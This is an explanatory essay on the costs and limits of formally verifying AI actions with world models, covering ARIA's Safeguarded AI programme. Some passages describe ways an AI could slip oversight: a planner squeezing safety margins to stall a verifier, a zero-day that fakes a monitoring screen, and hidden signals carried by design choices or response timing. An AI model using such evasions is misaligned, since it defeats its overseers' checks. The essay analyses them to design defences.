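The function x − x² has a curvature of 2. A verifier can bound it on each piece with the tangent line at the piece's midpoint. The error is at most a quarter of the square of the piece's width, so K is exactly λ/8. The tangent at 0.5 is flat at a height of 0.25, and with it the verifier can close the whole domain without splitting it.

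These counts assume that the peak is in the middle of a box. If it falls on a corner where boxes meet, 2ⁿ boxes touch it, or 1,024 with ten variables. Repeated halving can easily cause this, since the first cut goes through the middle of the domain. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) describes how to deal with the cluster by proving that a box around a known solution contains no other, then removing that whole box from the search.

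Bounds whose error shrinks with the square of a box's width usually require the harm's slope to change gradually, which rules out a valve that suddenly freezes shut. But if the harm falls away from a sharp peak like the sides of a cone, the margin widens so quickly that even with an error proportional to the box's width, the refinement needed is only about log(1/ε). Kannan and Barton show that limits on the allowed conditions can also make such a bound sufficient. However, they found that boxes can cluster just outside those limits, because the search has to prove that each nearby condition with greater harm is not allowed.

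### Paying for data

When the margin concerns an unknown rate or average, the cost is in samples. To tell on which side of the threshold an average lies, with a chance of error δ, takes about:

2 × variance × ln(1/δ) / margin²

*The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) proves the same scaling for many unknowns at once.

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, studied how many samples it takes to decide whether the lowest of several averages is above a threshold. The equivalent question for harm is whether the highest rate is below a threshold. They found that a pass and a fail require very different numbers of samples. Engineers have to test every unknown rate to establish a pass, so the samples add up, but they need to show only that one rate is above the threshold to establish a fail.

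Their formula gives a minimum average number of tests for any procedure that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the valve is good or bad. With a limit of 10%, the minimum for one valve is:

| Valve's true rate of sticking | Tests needed on average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 | Pass |
| 5% | 159 | Pass |
| 8% | 1,119 | Pass |
| 20% | 60 | Fail |

The first figure is higher than the earlier 29 clean tests because that plan often rejected good valves. Nine valves at 2% and one at 8% need about 1,580 tests in total, 71% of them on the 8% valve because its margin is thin.

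If one of the ten valves stuck in 20% of surges, about 60 tests could be enough, but only if the engineers knew which valve to test. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that even the best method has to try every option a certain number of times. Their method, Murphy Sampling, always assumes that some option is on the wrong side of the threshold and tests the one that looks most likely to be. In the long run, it divides the tests in the ideal proportions whether or not that assumption is true, while two standard methods each do so in only one of those cases.

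When the harm varies over a continuous domain and each piece needs its own noisy samples, a smaller margin increases both the number of pieces and the number of samples each piece needs. The number of pieces grows like the integral of 1/marginᵈ, and each needs about 1/margin² samples, so the total number of samples grows like the integral of 1/margin^(d+2). If the harm is x − x², lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.26 takes 2.7 times as many pieces but about 56 times as many samples.

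### Mapping the whole boundary

Sometimes the engineers want a map of every condition in which an action is safe, instead of a verdict on a fixed domain. This is harder because the margin is zero everywhere on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, so they have to leave a band around that boundary undecided.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, ask for a set that contains the whole boundary and only points where the value is within ε of the threshold. A peak is usually a single point, but a boundary in d variables typically has d − 1 dimensions. One of their examples is an aircraft wing with four design parameters and a slow simulation that computes the maximum take-off weight. For four variables and an ε of 0.01, their results give these rough numbers of evaluations, ignoring constant factors:

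| What is known about the function | Growth of the cost | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Its slope is limited | ε^(−d) | 100,000,000 |
| Its slope also changes gradually | ε^(−d/2) | 10,000 |
| It is also bowl-shaped, with the boundary well inside the domain | ε^(−(d−1)/2) | 1,000 |

In the first two cases, a uniform grid already achieves the best worst-case growth rate possible for any method that chooses its points by a fixed rule. The proof uses a flat function with a possible hidden bump, as in the constant example. The targeted method can still save a lot of work when it quickly discards most of the domain. The engineers should therefore ask for a full map only if the controller needs one.

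### Structure that lowers the cost

The exponent d counts only the variables that affect the bound on harm. If two of ten variables matter and the smallest margin is 0.01, targeted splitting near a smooth peak takes about 100 pieces, instead of the 10¹⁰ it would take if all ten mattered. Removing demand from the tank's calculation reduces the number of pieces in the same way.

Monotonicity can remove the need for a search. If harm rises with every variable, the worst case is where all the variables are at their highest, and one calculation there shows whether the action is safe. With noisy data, the saving is smaller but still large. Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, studied drug trials that seek the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target, typically 33%. If toxicity always rises with the dose, then as the allowed chance of error approaches zero,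 the ideal plan tests only that dose and its two neighbours, however many doses there are. They doubt that the number of doses is also irrelevant at more ordinary levels of confidence.

When a verifier can bound independent parts of the harm separately, the numbers of pieces add instead of multiplying. Suppose the harm is the sum of two terms, each with its own variable and a bounding error equal to the piece's width. If the smallest margin is 0.01, each term can have an error of up to 0.005, so a uniform grid needs 200 pieces per variable. That makes 400 pieces if the verifier bounds the terms separately and 40,000 if it splits both variables together. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) also breaks a function into blocks. It proves that its search converges under certain conditions, but a convergence proof doesn't give the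 number of pieces.

A test of one unknown rate can also provide evidence about others when the rates depend linearly on shared features. *Optimal Thresholding Linear Bandit* (2024) shows that the number of tests needed then depends on the margins and on how much the chosen tests reveal about those features.

Choosing a different action may reduce the refinement needed the most. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) shows that finding k good options among n, of which m are good, should take about (n/m) × k samples, apart from the effect of the margins. Earlier results suggested that the number of samples grows with n. If 100 of 1,000 possible actions are good enough, finding one takes on the order of 10 samples rather than 1,000. A verifier still has to prove that the chosen action is safe, but it can pick one with a wide margin.

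### Planners and attackers that seek thin margins

A thin margin over a large region needs the most refinement, as with the constant function. A planner can also produce this case if it is rewarded for storing more water, because it will propose the highest level that might pass, and most of its proposals will be close to the threshold. If this reduces the margins from 0.05 to 0.01, each unknown rate needs about 25 times as many samples. An attacker who can influence the conditions could deliberately create thin margins to keep the verifier busy or block a useful action.

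The average computation needed to verify past proposals is therefore a poor guide once the planner improves. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the estimated computation from the benefit of each proposal, so that the planner is rewarded for leaving a wider margin. This doesn't stop an attacker, so the verifier also needs a fixed limit on computation for each request and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit.

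### Estimating the cost before starting

The engineers can estimate the integral from a small number of points:

1. Choose points spread evenly over the domain and compute the harm at each. If any value is above the threshold, the action fails.
2. Compute the verifier's bound on a few small pieces, then on pieces half as wide. If the error halves, it is proportional to the width. If it falls to a quarter, it is proportional to the width squared. Either way, the measurements also give K.
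3. At each point, compute (K/margin)ᵈ, or (K/margin)^(d/2) for the squared kind. Multiply the average by the volume of the domain.
4. Search for the peak and add more points around it, giving each point a weight equal to the volume it represents.
5. Multiply by the time per piece, and roughly double the result to cover the larger pieces that the verifier bounds before splitting them.

Ten evenly spaced points from 0.05 to 0.95 are enough for the easier versions of x − x². They give estimates of 10.3 for a threshold of 0.30 and 27.4 for 0.26, almost exactly the true integrals. With a threshold of 0.251, they give 71 instead of 95, because none of the points is close enough to the peak. This error is usually much worse with many variables, because evenly spread points rarely come near the peak, and the estimate can be far too low. The estimate is still useful for rejecting a plan, because if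 even a low estimate is more refinement than is feasible, the true amount probably is too.

The table of valve tests serves the same purpose for data. At the earlier price of £100 per test, it costs about £5,200 to approve a valve that sticks in 2% of surges and about £15,900 to approve one that sticks in 5%. Raising the water was worth £10,000, so the engineers should pay to approve only the valve that sticks in 2%.

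### When to give up

Before they start, the engineers should choose m₀, the smallest margin they are willing to refine the model for. If the error is at most K times the width, they can stop splitting any piece narrower than m₀/K. A piece that is still open at that width must contain a point where the harm is above the threshold or less than m₀ below it, so further splitting could only help with margins smaller than m₀. This limits the total to about (K/m₀)ᵈ pieces, or up to 2ᵈ times as many with repeated halving.

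That limit may still be too high, so they should also track the number of open pieces after each round. In this table, the bounding error equals the width for the constant harm as well.

| Width of the pieces | x − x², threshold 0.30 | x − x², threshold 0.26 | Constant 0.25, threshold 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
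| 1/32 | 0 | 9 | 32 |
| 1/64 | 0 | 9 | 64 |
| 1/128 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the number of open pieces doubles every round, none are closing, and the margin may be thin everywhere. If it grows by a factor of about 1.4, the open pieces are probably clustered around a smooth peak. With d variables, all halved in each round, these factors become 2ᵈ and 2^(d/2). To decide whether to continue, the engineers can project the growth forward to the width m₀/K and stop at once if the total is over budget. A run of rounds without progress doesn't prove that the search is hopeless, since in the last column the number falls from 64 to 0 in a single round.

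Under Kaufmann and colleagues' rule for noisy tests, testing stops with a pass when the upper confidence limit for every unknown is below the threshold, and with a fail when the lower limit for any unknown is above it. The limits have to come from confidence sequences because the engineers check them after every test. The engineers also need to set a maximum number of tests, in case an unknown lies exactly on the threshold.

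When the budget runs out, the open pieces or undecided unknowns show where the margin may be too thin. The engineers can forbid the action in those conditions, look for a tighter bound there, or change the action to widen the margin. Lowering the proposed water level slightly may be much easier than proving that the original level is safe.

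## Whether this works for world models of general AI

The tank has only a few unknowns that matter. An AI system that writes software, runs equipment and talks to people could cause harm in far more ways, and researchers disagree about whether a world model could cover them all and still approve useful actions. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and that it can treat human behaviour as a set of possibilities. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, accurate models of the world are possible.

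We can test these claims on a controller that routes power through an electricity grid and on an AI agent that writes programs and runs them on a company's computers. For each, we ask how many unknowns determine whether an action is safe, whether engineers can observe those unknowns, and how wide the margins are.

### How much detail the specification requires

A world model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact, as Ammann argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). For example, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the temperature. Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but a model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. That simplification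 has no certified error bound, so the example shows that a coarse model can be useful, but not that one can support a proof.

The claim works well for the grid. In a standard simplified model, a fixed share of each district's demand flows through each power line. Suppose a line can safely carry 430 megawatts (MW), and engineers know that 340 MW of its load comes from elsewhere.

| District | Demand | Share that crosses the line | Most it can add |
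|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 to 180 MW | 50% | 90 MW |
| B | 50 to 250 MW | 1% | 2.5 MW |

The upper bound is 432.5 MW, so the verdict is undecided. If the engineers learned that district B needs only 50 MW, the bound would be 430.5 MW and the verdict would still be undecided. But if a meter showed that district A needs at most 175 MW, the bound would fall to exactly 430 MW and the action would pass. The grid's layout therefore makes A the better district to measure, even though B's range is wider.

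A real controller also has to handle failures, because when a line breaks, its power shifts to other lines. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs of failures. Checking them takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't require a model of what people do with the electricity.

Other specifications need much finer detail. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Segerie and Kolly, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains an earlier version of Dalrymple's proposal, in which the world model would go down to quantum chemistry. A commenter with years of experience in that field replied that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A verifier that had to check an AI's designs for new materials this way could approve very few of them.

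Critics also doubt that a model can leave out much of the world when a capable AI chooses the actions. Leaving out a variable is safe only if it can't affect the harm, and the AI may find ways to cause harm that nobody has considered. Proponents answer that how much the model can leave out depends on the specification. Engineers don't need to model the climate to prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size. Proving that a program never writes to a particular file takes a fairly small model, but proving that it never harms anyone could require a model of almost everything.

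### The exploit and the harmless program

The disagreement is sharpest over software. In the discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked how a world model could guarantee something as simple as a screen that shows which program is running. An agent could write a program that falsifies the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. Roger asked whether the model would have to include every zero-day, or whether all the software and hardware would need proofs. He also asked whether verified computers cost about as much as ordinary ones.

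Suppose the agent submits 1,000 programs, and one contains an exploit. The verifier has to block all 1,000 unless the world model can distinguish that program from the others. To do so, the model must contain detailed knowledge of how software fails, which is most of the knowledge a coarse model was meant to leave out. Critics on LessWrong conclude that a conservative model helps little, because the hard part is predicting the world well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later wrote in the same discussion that Roger's objection "holds up".

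Proponents reply that the verifier can work without recognising exploits if it approves only programs that come with a proof that they stay within narrow limits, such as reading one file and returning a number. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, describes such a gatekeeper in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI has to supply both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification, and checking the proof takes little computation. For machines that make DNA, Omohundro suggests a list of sequences that a biosafety board has already approved. The gatekeeper needs no knowledge of biology, because it only checks whether a sequence is on the list.

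The agent's world model can be small for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

This is a good answer for programs with a precise purpose, but the verifier will block any harmless program that nobody can prove safe. The proof also depends on the operating system and the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Roger said he would be surprised if an AI that does useful work soon had even the guarantee about the screen.

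A single flaw in the software a program can reach is enough to change the verdict, so narrow permissions greatly reduce the number of unknowns. If a program can call only three of an operating system's 1,000 functions, and the barrier around it is sound, the engineers can leave the other 997 unexamined. Unlike with the tank, they can also read the code, so a zero-day is usually a consequence of the code that nobody has worked out, and enough computation could reveal it without any experiment.

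### People as a set of possibilities

For the grid, a set of possible behaviours is useful only with an extra assumption, such as that households act independently. Suppose 100,000 homes each have a 2-kilowatt kettle that is on 5% of the time. The kettles use 10 MW on average, and under that assumption the total will almost never exceed 11 MW. Without it, the model must allow for all the kettles being on at once, so the upper bound is 200 MW.

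Records of total demand can justify a bound much closer to 11 than to 200. But people don't always act independently, since many may put the kettle on when a popular television programme ends. An attacker who controlled internet-connected heaters could switch them all on at once, which wouldn't appear in records of ordinary evenings. The engineers therefore need a separate limit on how much equipment an attacker could control.

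Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people whose actions don't average out. Ammann considers the approach a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains, but not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

The agent has the same problem as the chatbot whenever people read its output. If the model allows that any message could persuade an employee to reveal a password, the verifier has to block every message. Ammann proposes limiting how much information the AI can choose to send. If a proof shows that a solution is correct and that no other solution exists, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 designs all meet the specification, the choice among them can convey 10 bits, enough to hide a short signal.

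A commenter on the post suggested extending this into a model of people by assuming that messages shorter than a certain number of bits can't manipulate anyone. They admitted that nobody knows the right number, and that an AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer. Most useful output is also far longer than a few bits, and a 1,000-word report would exceed any limit people could be confident in.

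### Whether a dangerous planner implies an accurate model

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If AI can become that dangerous, they argue, it must be possible to build accurate enough models. They also suggest that a world model may be simpler than the AI's strategy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good chess strategy.

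Their reply gives a reason to think accurate models are possible, but a verifier needs a model that people can check. An AI's predictions may depend on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The planner also has an easier task than the verifier. To cause a blackout, an AI might only need to know about one badly adjusted safety switch, whereas engineers who want to prove that no action causes a blackout may need to know about all of them. A planner can also correct its mistakes as it goes, so it can succeed with predictions that are too inaccurate to support a proof.

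The comparison with chess fits the agent better than it fits the grid, because a processor's instructions have exact definitions, much like the rules of a game. Engineers also know the physics of the grid well, but they still have to collect the facts about its equipment and users.

Small errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues take a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a plan is safe in the model, it is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least:

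(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001 and the grid controller acts once a minute, this gives 99.4% over an hour but only 87% over a day.

### Proving that a backup can take over

Verifying a shorter period helps with this, and it can also reduce how much of the model needs refining. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The verifier checks only a few steps ahead that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the advanced controller is about to take the system out of the region where recovery is possible, the backup takes over.

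For the grid, the backup might disconnect some customers to prevent a wider blackout. The engineers would need good predictions for the next few minutes and a proof that the backup works. They could use a coarse model of next week's demand.

For the agent, the backup might restore a saved copy of the company's files. This can undo a deletion, but it can't recall data a program has already sent to someone else. The world model can therefore be coarse about changes to files that have a safe copy, but it has to be precise about network access.

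### How wide the margins are

Engineers can measure the grid's margins in megawatts and widen them by keeping spare capacity on each line. But a controller rewarded for cutting costs will tend to use up that capacity, so the engineers should set a minimum that the controller can't go below.

Programs have no such margin. Changing one character can turn a safe program into an exploit, so a proof about one program may give no information about a similar one. Splitting a range of conditions into smaller pieces relies on nearby points behaving alike, so it suits the grid better than code. For the agent, the savings have to come from structure, such as a set of permissions that makes a class of programs safe at once.

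### AI that does the refining

If people can't do all this work, AI might. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one AI system would choose which phenomenon to add to the world model next, and others would write that part of the model.

AI has become very good at finding proofs. In early 2025, Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cited as evidence that success rates on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified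 it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, so people only need to understand that code and the statement it checks, even if the proof is 17 million lines long. Refinement can divide the work the same way. An AI can suggest which group of states to split or which fact rules out a false alarm, and if the verifier checks each step, a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't make the bound wrong.

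A direct proof may still be out of reach for some systems, and Ammann gives the example of a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. Ammann sees more promise in neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence proves the required property, and checking one takes far less work than finding it. A common kind assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system settles.

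Suppose f is how far the grid's frequency is from normal, and p is the imbalance between supply and demand. At each step the controller changes f to f/2 + p, and p to p/2. The search for a certificate might go like this:

1. The AI proposes |f| + |p| as the number.
2. The checker finds a counterexample. If f is 0 and p is 1, the next values are 1 and 1/2, so the number rises from 1 to 1.5.
3. The AI gives the imbalance more weight, because it disturbs the frequency one step later. It proposes |f| + 4|p|.
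4. The checker proves that this number falls by at least a quarter at every step. Both f and p must therefore shrink towards zero.

The grid was stable, so the counterexample exposed a fault in the certificate, not in the controller. Like a false alarm in an abstraction, it showed what to change, but here the AI changed the certificate and not the world model. Ammann wants the programme's software to store certificates beside the world models they apply to, retrieve the counterexamples when a certificate fails, and give both to the AI agents for the next round of search. The software would also record dead ends and recheck only what a change affects.

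None of this supplies missing data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only the axioms of mathematics, but no axioms determine how often a valve sticks or how much power a district will use. Nor can a proof show which theory is right when several fit all the available observations. AI can plan experiments and perhaps run them, but the valve still has to pass its 29 tests without a failure.

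A proof checker also can't detect a hazard that the AI has left out of the world model, so it is reasonable to let AI split the model freely but require evidence for every possibility it removes. Ammann similarly argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that narrow AI systems should help human experts write models that people can audit, because full automation would expose the result to the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception. In 2026, Ammann still listed how much AI can help as an open question, since the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

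### ARIA's change of course

The Safeguarded AI programme has changed its plans because AI improved so quickly. It belongs to ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and has a budget of £59 million. Under its 2024 thesis, the programme was going to develop specialised AI that could use its tools, then demonstrate the whole system on physical applications.

Dalrymple, then the director, cancelled the specialised AI in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive soon without its help. According to Ammann, the programme moved the £18 million for this work to its tools for modelling and proof.

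In 2026 Ammann's programme also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. The physical demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot. That plan assumed developers might hold back AI with dangerous uses, and the programme concluded that developers had not done so. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, from May 2026, sets out the new direction.

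Cybersecurity also has a better record to build on. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed for proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system, but AI may be able to change that. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple favoured demonstrating a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on. The firewall would protect a grid using a proof about software, so it would not require a model of the grid.

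The reasons for the change don't include any finding that world models of physical systems don't work. But we are now likely to get less evidence about them, because the cancelled round could have provided some. The first-round projects are continuing, including one on medicine supply chains, and grid management remains a longer-term goal. The new projects should provide much more evidence about the agent than about the grid controller.

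### Findings that should move a funder

Demonstrations would be more informative than further argument. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI proposal took shape but doesn't believe its core claims. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. Someone pointed out in reply that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding tests of it.

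In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Greenblatt advised building small prototypes that test the most doubtful assumptions first. Greenblatt expected them to fail and thought it better to find out early. In a later review, one of the post's authors said the lack of prototypes was the main reason for not recommending more such approaches to policymakers.

A fair test shouldn't demand certainty. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that advocates expect to guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the programme's science and technology lead, replied that the approach doesn't depend on such a guarantee, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

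These measurements would test the disputed claims directly:

| What to measure | Reason to invest more | Reason to invest less |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns that decide the verdict when a grid model doubles in size | Their number hardly rises | Their number doubles or worse |
| Useful, harmless programs that pass within a fixed budget | Most of them | Only very simple ones |
| Known hazards, secretly removed from the model, that the team finds before a pass | Nearly all | Few |
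| Margins after the planner has learned what the verifier accepts | They stay wide | They shrink towards zero |
| Cause of the verdicts that remain undecided | Too little computation | Facts that nobody can safely observe |

The last row matters most for deciding what kind of work to fund. If computation is the obstacle, better AI may remove it without a special programme, as Dalrymple concluded about the specialised AI. If facts are missing, money for sensors, test sites and safe experiments is likely to achieve more than money for provers. On current evidence, the agent's obstacle is mostly computation, as long as its programs have a precise purpose and little contact with people. The grid controller faces both obstacles, so it needs both kinds of work.

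Success in both cases still wouldn't show that the approach works for general AI. Ammann hopes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect each new AI system to take less work to verify once the specifications and methods exist. A funder can test that second expectation by paying for a second grid after the first and recording how much of the original model the engineers reuse. If the tenth application takes as much work as the first, the approach will be limited to the few places where a proof is worth that much work.
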